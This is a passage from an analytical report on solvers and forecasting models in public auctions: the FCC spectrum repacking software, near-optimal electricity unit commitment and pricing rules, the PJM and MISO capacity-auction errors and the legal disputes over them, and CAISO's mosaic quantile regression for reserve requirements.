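The ratios are a better guide. If the later study's range held for the real bill of $10.05 billion, the best ready-made solver would have added between $2.2 billion and $4.5 billion to it. The $18.2 billion that wireless companies had bid when the auction met its closing conditions would still have covered the higher cost. The amount of spectrum would then have stayed the same, but less money would have gone towards the federal deficit. The true gain from SATFC was probably smaller, because without it the FCC would have improved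 whatever solver it used instead.

SATFC's developers produced all of these estimates, and Newman and colleagues acknowledge support from the FCC and the consulting firm Auctionomics. But the simulator and the test problems are public, so others can repeat the work.

### The solvers before and after the bidding

SATFC gave only yes-or-no answers, but the FCC also needed the best available answers on how much spectrum to try to clear and which channel each remaining station should finally have. TV Tech's *FCC Favors Feasibility Repacking Model* (2014) reports that the agency considered this kind of optimization too slow to run while stations were bidding. It used integer programs before and after the bidding instead. Jean Kiddoo, who later chaired the FCC's auction task force, and her co-authors write in *Operations Research Enables Auction to Repurpose Television Spectrum for Next-Generation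 Wireless Technologies* that this work combined optimization models, ways of breaking large problems into parts, and methods that improve an existing answer by reworking one portion at a time. Route Fifty's *Math behind spectrum reallocation* (2016) reports that the system ran on 175 cloud servers.

The FCC published the mathematical formulation in *Application Procedures for Broadcast Incentive Auction Scheduled to Begin on March 29* (2015). To choose the clearing target, the software solved a series of integer programs and turned each result into a constraint on the next. Five programs kept as many Canadian stations as possible out of the frequencies the FCC wanted to sell. Four more let as many American stations as possible bid on the options they preferred. The software then looked for the plan in which television stations left in those frequencies would impair the fewest wireless licences,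 weighted by population.

This last step estimated interference county by county to keep the calculation manageable. The procedure then required a more careful calculation on a grid of two-kilometre squares, and the FCC would reject any target that failed it.

The final channel plan followed four priorities, in order:

1. Keep as many stations as possible on their existing channels.
2. Reduce the worst new interference that any station would suffer.
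3. Avoid moving the stations that would be most expensive to move.
4. Make use of channel 5 and avoid channel 14, which can create conflicts with two-way radio systems.

The FCC let the second step choose any plan that kept at least 95 per cent of the maximum number of stations in place. Under a strict ranking, keeping one more station in place would have outweighed any amount of interference. If at most 1,000 stations can stay, a plan that keeps 960 in place with a worst case of 1 per cent interference beats one that keeps all 1,000 with a worst case of 3 per cent. A plan that keeps only 940 is ineligible, however little interference it causes.

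The solver used rough scores for moving costs. A full-power station in one of the 30 largest markets scored 5, one elsewhere scored 3, and a low-power "Class A" station scored 1. Stations got extra points for features such as an antenna on a tower over 1,000 feet tall, or a site like the Empire State Building. The interference totals were also approximate. They added up the interference from each neighbour separately, so they counted a viewer twice if two neighbours affected the same home. An exact count would have needed millions more variables and tens of millions more constraints. The approximation can only overstate a station's interference, so any error favours the station.

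These choices are policy decisions expressed mathematically. A different order of priorities would have moved different stations, and no solver could determine which order was right. The FCC sought public comment on the procedure before adopting it.

INFORMS (2018), the professional society that gave the FCC an award for the project, credits optimization with saving an estimated $200 million in moving costs. Gurobi (2019), whose solver the FCC used for these programs, describes the answers as "optimal or near-optimal". Falling slightly short of the optimum was much less serious here than it would have been in the reverse auction, because the bidding had already fixed every payment. A slightly worse plan would only have moved a few more stations or made some moves cost more.

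### What outsiders could check

In July 2013, long before the auction, the FCC released early versions of the two constraint files, with a technical appendix explaining how it had generated them from data on American stations, Canadian and Mexican allotments, and two-way radio systems. A notice in January 2014 described possible feasibility checks but included no computer code, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Releases Information Related to Repacking Process* (2014). The workshop the next month was open to the public and webcast.

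At the workshop, Tarnutzer, an FCC official, explained how the agency was testing checkers for speed and certainty. Its test program gave stations random bids, let the highest bidder keep a channel, checked whether each of the others could still fit, and then repeated these steps. The FCC later released the software that generated the constraint files, and it released SATFC as open-source code. TV Tech's *Latest FCC Auction Software Sucks Up Computer Power* reports that anyone could use the two together to run checks much like the FCC's.

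Outsiders could therefore look for specification errors as well as solver errors. An engineer writing in TV Tech's *FCC Provides More TV Station Repacking Information* advised broadcasters to concentrate on the assumptions behind the constraint files. He cited a proposal to calculate coverage on a stand-in channel instead of a station's actual one, which he thought would help some stations more than others. The advice was sensible because no feasibility check would have exposed a bad assumption in the files.

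Less is public about how the FCC tested the complete system. The agency held practice and mock auctions so that bidders could learn the software and ask questions, and the FCC (2016) announced one of each for the wireless companies. These sessions could expose confusing screens or crashes, but bidders could not use them to confirm that the software processed everyone's bids correctly. The FCC hired independent checkers to do that. The Smith Institute, a British mathematical consultancy, says it verified all of the auction's bidding algorithms, optimization models and constraint generation. In a later spectrum sale, it checked that the software matched the published design. Such checks suit an auction whose rules fill hundreds of pages, but a contractor's short description of its own work is weaker evidence than a published test report.

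During the auction, each owner could see its own station's status and prices, and a measure of how many channels were still open in the bands the station could move to. But under the FCC's *Broadcast Incentive Auction Scheduled To Begin on March 29, 2016* (2015), a UHF station was shown as "frozen—provisionally winning" both when the software had proved that the station could not fit and when it had merely failed to find a channel for it. Owners had no reason to complain about timeouts, which could only help them. Taxpayers could not see which freezes were timeouts, although they had reason to care.

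The bids became public after two years, but the practice problems used to choose SATFC's settings have never been released. Without those problems, nobody can repeat the search for the settings. The settings are in the public code, though, so anyone can test the solver on new problems. Researchers who had studied the auction put a copy of the solver in a public archive in 2024, listed as Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues' *FCC SATFC*.

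Since 2019, outsiders have had most of what they need to rerun the reverse auction: the bids, the rules, the constraint files and the solver. An exact rerun would still be difficult, because whether a check times out depends on the computer as well as the problem. A faster machine would solve some of the checks that timed out in 2016, and from the first of these onwards, the rerun could freeze different stations at different prices.

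## US electricity auctions: when nearly optimal answers move money

While stations were bidding, the FCC's auction needed only yes-or-no answers from its solver, but American electricity operators need the best answer or one very close to it. Every day they have a few hours to schedule hundreds of power plants for the next day. They can rarely prove that their schedule is the best, and the one they choose determines which plants run and what each plant earns.

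### What the operator solves

In the day-ahead auction, each generator submits an offer with a cost for starting up, an hourly cost for being on at all (the no-load cost) and a cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) produced. It also reports its plant's limits, such as the least it can produce without shutting down. The operator then solves the unit commitment problem, deciding which plants to run in each hour and how much each should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest total cost.

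Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (2008), give a compact version. For plant *i* in hour *t*, u(*i*, *t*) is 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off, and s(*i*, *t*) is 1 if it starts up in that hour. Its output is q(*i*, *t*), and r(*i*, *t*) is the spare output it holds in reserve. The operator minimises the sum, over all plants and hours, of

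MC(*i*)·q(*i*, *t*) + N(*i*)·u(*i*, *t*) + SU(*i*)·s(*i*, *t*),

where MC is the cost per MWh, N the no-load cost and SU the start-up cost. The main constraints are:

- Output matches demand in every hour: Σᵢ q(*i*, *t*) = D(*t*).
- Output and reserve together exceed demand by a set share ρ: Σᵢ [q(*i*, *t*) + r(*i*, *t*)] ≥ (1 + ρ)·D(*t*).
- A plant that is on stays between its minimum and maximum: K⁻(*i*)·u(*i*, *t*) ≤ q(*i*, *t*) and q(*i*, *t*) + r(*i*, *t*) ≤ K⁺(*i*)·u(*i*, *t*).
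- Output changes by no more than R(*i*) from one hour to the next.
- A plant that has just started stays on for a minimum number of hours, and one that has just stopped stays off for a minimum number.

Real versions add the transmission network and several kinds of reserve. The reserve requirement is an input that someone has to choose, and in California a learned forecast helps set it.

The problem is hard because u and s can only be 0 or 1. Sioshansi and colleagues worked with 276 plants in New England. Over 24 hours, that makes 6,624 on-off decisions, and the number of combinations has 1,995 digits.

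Once the operator has a schedule, it holds the on-off decisions fixed and calculates what one more MWh would cost in each hour at each place. Every seller there gets that price. Producing one more MWh does not change a plant's start-up cost, so the price leaves that cost out and the plant can lose money. Suppose demand is 100 MWh in a single hour. One plant supplies 90 MWh at $20 per MWh, and a second, which charges $50 per MWh plus $400 to start, supplies the other 10. The price is $50, so the second plant takes in $500 and spends $900. Operators cover the missing $400 with a make-whole payment, which equals a plant's offered costs minus its revenue over the day, or zero if revenue is higher.

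### Two ways of searching

Until the mid-2000s, most operators used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the rule that supply must match demand with a trial price λ(*t*) for electricity in each hour. The software minimises total cost plus Σₜ λ(*t*)·[D(*t*) − Σᵢ q(*i*, *t*)], where D(*t*) is demand and q(*i*, *t*) is the output of plant *i*. No constraint then ties one plant to another, so the software can solve a small, easy problem for each plant separately. If the plants together produce too little at six in the evening, it raises that hour's price and solves again. Because each plant is either on or off, supply almost never matches demand exactly, and a final procedure uses hand-written rules to switch plants on or off until it does.

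The alternative, mixed-integer programming, solves the whole problem at once. The solver first allows plants to be partly on, say 40 per cent. No real schedule can cost less than the solution to this easier problem. The solver then picks a plant and an hour, tries both "on" and "off", and repeats, dropping any branch that cannot improve on the best schedule found so far. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, has used this method commercially since 2005. California's operator followed in 2009. The method closes the gap further and also handles chains of hydroelectric dams and plants with several operating modes, which Lagrangian relaxation could only approximate.

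Neither method usually proves that its schedule is optimal. PJM stops its solver when the optimality gap falls below a threshold or time runs out, and uses the best schedule found by then.

Before the 1990s, it hardly mattered if a schedule was only nearly optimal. A monopoly utility that owned every plant spent 1 per cent more if its schedule cost 1 per cent more than the minimum. When different companies own the plants, choosing between two almost equally good schedules also affects which companies earn money.

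### Same cost, different winners

Suppose an operator accepts any schedule with a gap below 0.1 per cent. For eight hours of the day, the cheapest plants run at full capacity and leave 510 megawatts (MW) of demand to fill. Plants X and Y can each run only at 500 MW. X costs $35 per MWh and Y costs $35.125. A small flexible plant that costs $40 supplies the last 10 MW, so it sets the price.

If the operator uses X, the day costs $1,000,000, and X earns $5 on each of 4,000 MWh, or $20,000. If it uses Y, the day costs $1,000,500, Y earns $19,500 and X earns nothing. The schedule with Y costs 0.05 per cent more, so if the solver has proved that no schedule costs less than $1,000,000, it can stop at either one. The one it finds first may depend on the order of the plants in a file. If the operator uses Y, a make-whole payment doesn't help X, because X never ran and has no costs to recover.

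Johnson, Oren and Svoboda raised this problem in 1997. They used Lagrangian relaxation to schedule 17 stylised plants over a simulated week, with load data from Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. Payments to individual plants varied widely between near-optimal schedules with almost the same total cost. The three also pointed out that owners who noticed this could misstate their costs or limits to steer the software towards schedules that favoured them.

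Sioshansi and colleagues tested whether better solvers would stop nearly optimal schedules from changing what plants earn. Using the real offers for one day in New England, they produced eleven schedules by Lagrangian relaxation, with costs 0.53 to 1.82 per cent above the true minimum. In each schedule, between 109 and 141 of the 276 plants earned a different amount than they would have under the least-cost schedule. In one hour, all eleven schedules set a price more than $45 per MWh too high.

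Using mixed-integer programming, the solver found five schedules before the best one, all within 0.005 per cent of it. Two of the plants had submitted identical offers. They ran identically in the best schedule, but only one ran in each of the earlier five, and which one varied. A public body with a duty to treat like cases alike would find this hard to explain.

In a fuller model, closer to the one New England's operator actually solved, the solver found 38 schedules before it reached the best one. Schedules closer to the best total did not always bring plants' earnings closer to the correct amounts. The seventeenth schedule fell $13,987 short of the best total, and plants' earnings differed from the correct amounts by an average of $0.04 per MWh. The thirty-fourth fell only $111 short, but the average difference was $0.26 per MWh, which is $3,120 for a 500 MW plant running all day. These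 earnings include make-whole payments.

Sioshansi and Tignor, in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* (2012), simulated New England for all of 2005 and stopped the solver at optimality gaps of 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent, 0.0001 per cent and zero. Annual earnings and prices differed substantially between the runs. Peaking plants, which run only when demand is high, had the least predictable earnings, and prices varied most in places where transmission lines often filled up. That is unfortunate, because investors look at these prices when they decide where to build. The simulation reused a single February day's offers throughout the year, so it cannot show how owners would have adjusted, but it is the best evidence here that the differences don't cancel out over a year.

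*Solver Choice in the SEM* (2010), by the Irish market's operators, EirGrid & SONI, compared mixed-integer programming with the older method, Lagrangian relaxation. It reran 154 trading days with the data available after the event and 16 with the data available beforehand. Mixed-integer programming was given five minutes, then ten and thirty if the optimality gap was still too wide. It found a cheaper schedule than Lagrangian relaxation in more than 83 per cent of cases, yet consumers would have paid more in over 57 per cent of cases. The software minimised production costs, as the market's code required, and calculated prices in a separate step afterwards, so a cheaper schedule could lead to a higher price. EirGrid & SONI concluded that mixed-integer programming carried out the code better, but asked that any decision also consider consumers' bills. They also found that five minutes gave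 the best return on solving time, and that the older method's solutions were very good by comparison.

### How much the pricing rule can help

Make-whole payments reduce the unfairness. In the New England tests with Lagrangian relaxation, the average difference in earnings was between $5.57 and $73.66 per MWh without the payments and less than $0.40 with them. Most of the plants that a near-optimal schedule adds or drops are close to break-even, and with a make-whole payment such a plant earns zero whether or not it runs. But the payments don't compensate a profitable plant that is left out of the schedule, and the largest difference for a single plant stayed above $23,000 in every schedule.

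A stronger response is to change how the operator calculates the price. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs compared four pricing rules in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*. The standard rule fixes each plant as on or off, as scheduled. A "partial" rule lets scheduled plants count as partly on, so that some of their fixed costs enter the price. The other two rules let every plant count as partly on, whether or not it was scheduled. They are called "tight" and "loose" according to how closely their constraints follow the real problem. Under either one, the price does not depend on which schedule the solver found.

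In the example with X and Y, a fiftieth of plant Y would fill the last 10 MW under the tight rule, so the price would be $35.125. X would earn $500 if it ran and nothing if it did not, and Y would break even either way. The flexible plant would need a make-whole payment of $390. To measure the effect of changing schedules, Eldridge and colleagues add up the absolute changes in every plant's profit and in what consumers gain. Choosing the second schedule over the first moves $39,500 under the standard rule and $500 under the tight one.

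They also prove a limit on how much can move. If the operator computes prices from one of the relaxed models, the total redistribution is at most

2·(cost of the schedule − the solver's proven lower bound) + 4·(cost of the schedule − cost in the pricing model).

For the second schedule in the example, the solver's bound is $1,000,000 and the relaxed cost is $999,610, so the limit is 2 × 500 + 4 × 890 = $4,560. The operator can calculate this limit without knowing the best schedule, because it needs only its own answer, the solver's bound and the pricing model. The proof does not hold for the standard and partial rules, because their prices change with the schedule.

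Eldridge and colleagues then tested the four rules on a standard 96-plant system and on data from two days in 2009 in PJM's market, with about 1,000 plants. They kept every schedule the solver found within 0.1 per cent of the best known one and measured how much money each moved, as a share of the day's total cost:

| Pricing rule | 96 plants | PJM-sized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1% | 0.80% |
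| Partial | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Loose | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Tight | 0.12% | 0.01% |

At these averages, on a PJM day costing $30 million, $240,000 would change hands under the standard rule and $3,000 under the tight one. The tight rule did not raise the average bill in the PJM-sized tests, where consumers' energy payments were 1.76 times the cost of production under both rules.

The obstacle is adoption. When Eldridge and colleagues wrote, the American operators all had some version of pricing that let the fixed costs of quick-starting plants count toward prices. The best-known version belonged to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States. MISO let unscheduled plants affect the price only in narrow circumstances, so its version was closest to the partial rule, which has no guarantee and did worst on the smaller system. There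 is also no agreement that stable payments should outweigh other aims, such as simplicity or good incentives to build.

*Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), by researchers at two American national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, re-examines the question under a range of pricing schemes, with optimality gaps of 0.1 and 0.001 per cent. It describes the choice among near-optimal schedules as random in practice.

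Plant owners have one defence of their own, which is to tell the operator that a plant will be on whatever the solver decides. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018), an earlier version of their work, reported that owners did this for about 41 per cent of all offers in PJM's day-ahead market and 78 per cent of the plants switched on in MISO's. Many do so because the software models their plants badly, so the figures do not measure distrust of the solver. They do mean that the solver chooses freely among far fewer plants than the size of the problem suggests.

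An owner could also sue, arguing that the operator's schedule was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American test for overturning an agency's decision. As of 2018, nobody had tried. Eldridge and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the claim would be too weak or because owners did not know what the best schedule would have paid them. An owner would need everybody else's offers and a copy of the model to calculate that.

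### Late answers and wrong prices

In theory, a solver could hit its time limit without having found a schedule. Sioshansi and colleagues note that the operator would then have to use rules of thumb or a different method, but that this tends not to happen in practice.

When Ireland's electricity market opened in November 2007, its operator normally used Lagrangian relaxation and kept mixed-integer programming as a backup. It used the backup several times in the first months because of problems with the normal solver's output. A written policy set out when the operator could run the backup and when it could publish the result, mostly in cases of extreme prices. The policy mattered because an operator with two valid solutions that pay participants differently can choose who gains. The operator also told participants whenever it published a backup result and listed the cases each month. Europe's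 much larger coupled auction has fallback rules for days when it produces no common result.

Wrong prices need a different remedy because the power has already flowed by the time anyone notices. MISO's tariff, the rulebook that its federal regulator approves, has a procedure for a "continuing error", meaning software or a process that keeps working in a way the tariff does not allow. *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2025), by MISO's independent monitor, Potomac Economics, describes a case. In September 2025 the monitor found a fault in how MISO handled requests to relieve overloaded lines, and MISO determined that the fault had distorted the limits in its market for eight days. On 9 October the error caused MISO to hold back 6,000 MW of wind power in a single hour, while a nuclear and a coal unit were also out of action. MISO used the continuing-error procedure to reprice 19 hours, which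 changed the payments but could not recover the lost wind power.

Correcting prices this way is fairly uncontroversial when the sums are small and the error is recent. The two largest disputes concern capacity auctions, in which operators pay plants months or years ahead to be available, whether or not they produce electricity.

### PJM's auction for 2024/25

A capacity auction accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer accepted. If the operator overstates how much it needs, the bill can be wrong even when the calculation is perfect. In an example that the federal appeals court in Washington borrowed from the Supreme Court, four plants offer at $10, $20, $30 and $40 per unit. If three are enough, each gets $30, for a total of $90. If the operator overstates its needs by one plant, all four get $40, for a total of $160.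 If it overstates them by two, it seeks a fifth plant that nobody has offered, and the price goes to a preset cap.

The D.C. Circuit's *Maryland Office of People's Counsel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026) describes how this happened to PJM. In August 2022 PJM published the inputs for its 2024/25 auction, including the capacity needed in DPL South, a zone covering parts of Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. PJM had assumed that certain large power plants and solar farms would take part, and had added a large amount of backup to the requirement because it considered them relatively unreliable. They didn't bid, so the zone needed much less backup than PJM had added.

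Offers became binding on 13 December 2022. PJM noticed the problem before publishing any results, and on 23 December it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to let it change its tariff and lower the requirement. FERC agreed in February 2023. PJM finished the auction with the corrected requirement, and suppliers who would have earned more under the original one sued.

The suppliers relied on the filed-rate doctrine, under which a utility may charge only the rates it has on file with the regulator and may change them only for the future. An auction has no price on file before it runs, so the courts and FERC treat the auction's procedure as the rate. On 12 March 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with the suppliers. The tariff had required PJM to calculate the requirement, post it and then use it in the auction. Changing it after posting was retroactive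 because it altered the legal consequence of a past act. As Troutman Energy Report's *Third Circuit Upholds PJM Capacity Market Change but Prevents Retroactive Application* (2024) explains, the court left the new rule in place for later auctions.

FERC then told PJM to recalculate the results with the original requirement. There was not enough capacity to meet it, so the price rose to the cap. Customers paid $182.8 million more than they would have under the corrected requirement, and got 1.9 per cent more capacity.

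Meanwhile, on 22 April 2024, state agencies and customers had filed a complaint under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC replace an existing rate that is unjust or unreasonable. FERC (2024) rejected the complaint on 9 July, reasoning that it could not reach a result inconsistent with the Third Circuit's ruling. On 13 January 2026 the D.C. Circuit threw out that decision. The judges held that the earlier case had concerned only section 205, which covers new rates that a utility files, and that section 206 contains a narrow exception allowing some refunds. They did not order a refund, but sent the case back for FERC to decide whether the customers should get one.

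PJM, which had wanted the lower price from the beginning, argued against reopening the result. In comments to FERC in April 2026, PJM (2026) said it sympathised with the complaint but that the law allows refunds only from the date of a complaint onwards. The customers complained more than sixteen months after suppliers' offers became binding, but before the delivery year began and before anybody had paid for it. The dispute is about which of these events must come after the complaint for refunds to be allowed. PJM maintains that it is the offers becoming binding.

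Its second argument is that people had relied on the result. Suppliers had spent money to keep plants available, and PJM had collected and paid out the whole year's charges. Undoing that, it wrote, would be like trying to "unscramble an egg that was already consumed". It cites an owner in the affected zone that asked to close two units at its Vienna plant in March 2023, after the lower price came out, and withdrew the request in February 2025, after the price had risen. The example is weaker than it looks because the withdrawal came more than six months after the higher price. The general point is sounder, because suppliers must discount every price they are promised if a later complaint can always reopen an auction. FERC has given the same reason for refusing to rerun earlier auctions.

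PJM caught the mistake within days, and the regulator agreed that it was one, but the tariff had no correction rule when bidding opened.

### MISO's eight-year error

MISO had such a rule, but did not notice its error for years. In August 2025 it told participants about a coding fault in the software that estimates how often demand might exceed supply. The usual measure uses only each day's peak hour, but according to Husch Blackwell's *MISO to Adjust Settlement Statements for the 2025/26 Planning Resource Auction* (2025), the code had used every hour since 2017, when MISO prepared the figures for the 2018/19 year. This made the system look riskier than the standard intended, so MISO set its reserve targets too high and bought too much capacity. The auctions themselves followed those targets correctly. An independent monitor was watching the market throughout, which suggests that faults in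 plausible-looking inputs are hard to spot.

The 2025/26 auction, held in March 2025, had set a summer price of $666.50 per MW per day in both the north and the south of MISO's territory. MISO declared a continuing error and announced adjustments worth about $280 million. Companies that entered the auction with more capacity than they needed would pay money back, and those that were short would receive it. The power companies that objected calculated that the corrected summer price was in effect $292.20 in the south and $459.10 in the north. At those prices, a southern company with 1,000 MW to spare would lose $374,300 a day, or about $34 million over a 92-day summer.

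Under the tariff, the remedy could go back only one year from the date MISO gave notice, so the results for earlier years stood. Only about 10 per cent of participants were affected, because most utilities own their capacity or buy it before the auction.

Utility Dive reported that Pelican Power, which represents about 3,415 MW of plants in Louisiana and Texas, complained to FERC on 14 November 2025, and that a group of independent producers soon did the same. They argued that MISO was in effect rerunning a finished auction, which the filed-rate doctrine forbids. MISO replied that it was taking no new bids and setting no new clearing price. It argued that the tariff on file required it to correct continuing errors, so the doctrine required the adjustment, "however harsh". A municipal power agency in Mississippi and the Illinois attorney general opposed Pelican's complaint.

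MISO has the better legal case, since every bidder could have read the clause before bidding. Potomac Economics objected on economic grounds. It called the error unfortunate but insisted that the prices were efficient, as RTO Insider's *Planning Resource Auction (PRA)* (2025) reports, and asked FERC to reverse the adjustments. Companies had signed contracts and decided what to build or keep open before the auction took effect, using the information they had. A utility that had bought spare capacity in advance to avoid a high auction price could not undo the contract when MISO lowered that price five months later.

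## California's learned forecast of how much reserve to buy

Since February 2023, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has used a model fitted to past data to set how much spare capacity its auctions buy in case forecasts are wrong. The auctions take this figure as given, and no solver can check it. MISO's auctions also took a figure as given, and because it was faulty, MISO bought too much capacity for years.

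### Why an operator buys spare capacity

Grid operators plan around net load, which is demand minus the output of wind and solar farms. Gas plants, dams, batteries and imports have to supply it. Clouds can change net load within minutes, and California is more exposed to these changes than most places. Matsunobu's *Adapting Probabilistic Forecasts Based on Conditions* reports that renewable output there peaked at 117.3 per cent of demand on 20 April 2024.

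CAISO's real-time software schedules plants every 5 and 15 minutes, using forecasts for the next few intervals. If net load comes in 800 MW above forecast, plants that are already running must be able to raise their output by 800 MW in time. Minimizing cost alone does not ensure that they can. Since November 2016, CAISO has paid plants to keep room to raise or lower their output, through its "flexible ramping product".

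*Flexible Ramping Product Uncertainty Calculation and Implementation Issues* (Westendorf, 2018) describes a demand curve that values each extra megawatt of reserve by how much it should reduce the cost of shortages. The auction buys reserve until the next megawatt costs more than that value. The "requirement" is the most the auction will buy, which is where the curve ends.

At first CAISO set the requirement using a histogram of past forecast errors. For each hour, it collected the differences between forecast and later net load in the same hour of the previous 40 weekdays, or 20 weekend days. The 97.5th percentile became the upward requirement and the 2.5th percentile the downward one. Upward needs should exceed the requirement in about 25 of every 1,000 hours, and downward needs in another 25. The percentiles do not limit how large those shortfalls can be.

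CAISO's code for this simple method was wrong for more than a year. It was meant to compare the forecast for an interval with the updated forecast for the same interval, but it compared two neighbouring intervals in a single run. For example, if net load is 20,000 MW now, the forecast for the next interval is 21,000 MW and the update is 21,200 MW, the error is 200 MW. The code would have recorded −1,000 MW, which is the expected increase with its sign reversed. The upward requirement therefore shrank in the hours when net load was climbing fastest.

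Westendorf works for CAISO's independent monitor, the Department of Market Monitoring, which had questioned the odd hourly pattern in 2017 and found the cause in February 2018. The monitor estimated that CAISO had bought too little upward capacity in up to half of all 15-minute intervals. In those intervals CAISO bought 564 MW on average, while the correct requirement averaged 949 MW.

### The mosaic model

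Even a correct histogram gives the same reserve forecast for a clear day and a cloudy one. Market participants asked CAISO to use weather information, and on 1 February 2023 it switched to mosaic quantile regression.

Ordinary regression fits a curve through the average of the data. Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share τ of the observations should fall below. For observations (xᵢ, yᵢ), it looks for the curve *f* that minimises

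Σᵢ ρ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), where ρ(u) = τ·u if u ≥ 0, and ρ(u) = (τ − 1)·u if u < 0.

With τ = 0.975, an observation 100 MW above the curve adds 97.5 to the total, and one 100 MW below it adds 2.5. Raising the curve by 1 MW lowers the total by 0.975 for each observation above the curve and raises it by 0.025 for each one below. The two effects cancel when 2.5 per cent of observations lie above the curve.

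CAISO applies the method in two stages, described in the monitor's study of the model, *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (Jeong 2023). The original version used data from the previous 180 days, with separate fits for each area, each hour, and weekdays and weekends.

In the first stage, three regressions estimate how far load could exceed its forecast, and how far solar and wind could fall short of theirs. Each has the form a·F² + b·F + c, where F is the forecast. Call the results L, S and W, and call the corresponding histogram percentiles L₀, S₀ and W₀. With N₀ as the histogram percentile for net load, the "mosaic variable" is

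M = N₀ + (L − L₀) + (S − S₀) + (W − W₀).

The second stage sets the requirement at A·M² + B·M + C, fitting the coefficients to past net-load errors, again at the 97.5th percentile. Suppose the histogram values are 1,500 MW for net load, 600 for load, 900 for solar and 500 for wind. On a cloudy, calm day the first stage gives 650 for load, 1,200 for solar and 300 for wind, so M = 1,500 + 50 + 300 − 200 = 1,650. If the fitted coefficients are A = 0, B = 0.6 and C = 560, the requirement is 0.6 × 1,650 + 560 = 1,550 MW.

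CAISO needs the second stage because forecasts of load, solar and wind rarely all have large errors at once. If three independent errors follow bell curves and each has a 97.5th percentile of 500 MW, their sum has a 97.5th percentile of about 866 MW, not 1,500 MW. Harvey (2023), a member of CAISO's panel of outside expert advisers, the Market Surveillance Committee, objects in *Mosaic Design Performance and Conceptual Framework* that M still adds the three extremes as if they always coincided. The second regression can scale the sum down, but it uses the same curve whether one source is uncertain or all three are.

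CAISO also puts fixed limits on the model's output. It sets two upper limits at the 99th percentile of past errors, one for each hour and one for all hours together, and does not let the upward requirement fall below zero. Without these limits, Jeong found, the model's outputs ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW, and about 0.8 per cent were beyond 10,000 MW in either direction. For comparison, Motley, Zhou and Steckel (2022), in *Flexibility Products in Markets and Operations*, report that the highest demand ever recorded on CAISO's system was 52,061 MW. Motley (2023), in *Flexible Ramping Product Requirements*, reports that a limit set the requirement for CAISO's own area about 11 per cent of the time between February and October 2023.

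### Erring high and erring low

CAISO's model determines how much reserve customers pay for, whereas the learned settings in the spectrum auction affected only the solver's speed. Forecasting too much reserve and forecasting too little also have different costs.

Suppose errors follow a bell curve and the correct upward requirement is 1,400 MW, which falls short in about 25 of every 1,000 hours. A model that sets the requirement 200 MW too high cuts the shortfalls to about 13, but at $3 per megawatt each hour, customers pay an extra $600,000 over the 1,000 hours. A model that sets it 200 MW too low saves the same amount but raises the shortfalls to about 46. Operators have good reason to err high, because shortfalls raise prices and force them to find more power quickly, while unused reserve is much harder to notice.

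After CAISO's day-ahead auction, a process called residual unit commitment secures extra plants if the auction has scheduled less power than the forecast demand. Operators can add to that amount by hand, and on 1 July 2023 they began using the mosaic model to decide how much. Hildebrandt (2023), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, compared the results with a year earlier. In the third quarter the process required 74 per cent more capacity, mostly because of the operators' additions. Make-whole payments linked to it rose from $36 million to $46 million, and in October alone they rose from $4 million to $27 million. Hildebrandt, who heads the department, wrote that the new method "appears" to have raised costs. A year-on-year comparison cannot separate the model's effect from other changes, but the department recommended that CAISO stop using the model this way without a review.

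### The monitor's review

Jeong rebuilt the model and tested it on data from February to September 2023, for the group of western areas that had passed CAISO's test of having enough flexible capacity. The old histogram, recalculated from the same 180 days, was the comparison. These are the results for upward capacity in the 15-minute market:

| | Mosaic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals covered, all hours | 96% | 97% |
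| Average requirement, all hours | 1,367 MW | 1,510 MW |
| Average shortfall when not covered, all hours | 320 MW | 310 MW |
| Intervals covered, 4 pm to 9 pm | 95% | 96% |
| Average requirement, 4 pm to 9 pm | 1,765 MW | 1,801 MW |
| Average shortfall when not covered, 4 pm to 9 pm | 424 MW | 375 MW |

The mosaic model forecast a need for somewhat less reserve and fell short somewhat more often. In the evening, when California's grid is under most strain, it saved little and its shortfalls were larger.

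To test whether the weather forecasts helped, Jeong replaced the mosaic variable with random numbers and reran the regression. The average requirements were close to the real model's for most hours of the day. Between about 7 am and 11 am they differed by around 500 MW, so the real model had learned some pattern, but its coverage in those hours was lower.

A likely reason is the shortage of data on extreme errors. A weekday regression used about 514 observations and a weekend one about 205, but the 97.5th percentile depends mainly on the highest 2.5 per cent of them, about 13 and 5 points. Only 35 per cent of the fitted coefficients were statistically significant. The solar coefficients did best, at 65 per cent, but Harvey suspects that the model was partly learning the time of year. The regression for 6 pm to 7 pm on 15 June used data going back to mid-December, when the sun had already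 set by 6 pm.

Jeong also found that the part of the formula that gives the mosaic its name has no effect. The histogram values are constant within each sample, so removing them shifts M by a fixed amount, and the second regression offsets the shift. In the example above, M becomes 650 + 1,200 + 300 = 2,150, C falls from 560 to 260, and the requirement is still 1,550 MW.

Jeong argues that the model's first stage has a specification error. It predicts the gap between the 5-minute and 15-minute forecasts from the 15-minute forecast, so the 15-minute forecast appears on both sides of the equation. According to Jeong, the regression therefore measures how the two forecasts move together, minus one, and brings unintended information into the prediction.

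This objection is weaker than it sounds. CAISO knows the 15-minute forecast when it sets the requirement, so subtracting that forecast lowers the coefficient by exactly one and leaves the predicted margin the same. Suppose the upper end of the 5-minute load forecast rises by 1.03 MW for every extra megawatt in the 15-minute one. The regression then returns 0.03, meaning CAISO needs 30 MW more reserve for every extra 1,000 MW of forecast load. Jeong concedes that the effect on accuracy is unclear. The thin data and the random-number result are much stronger reasons to doubt the model.

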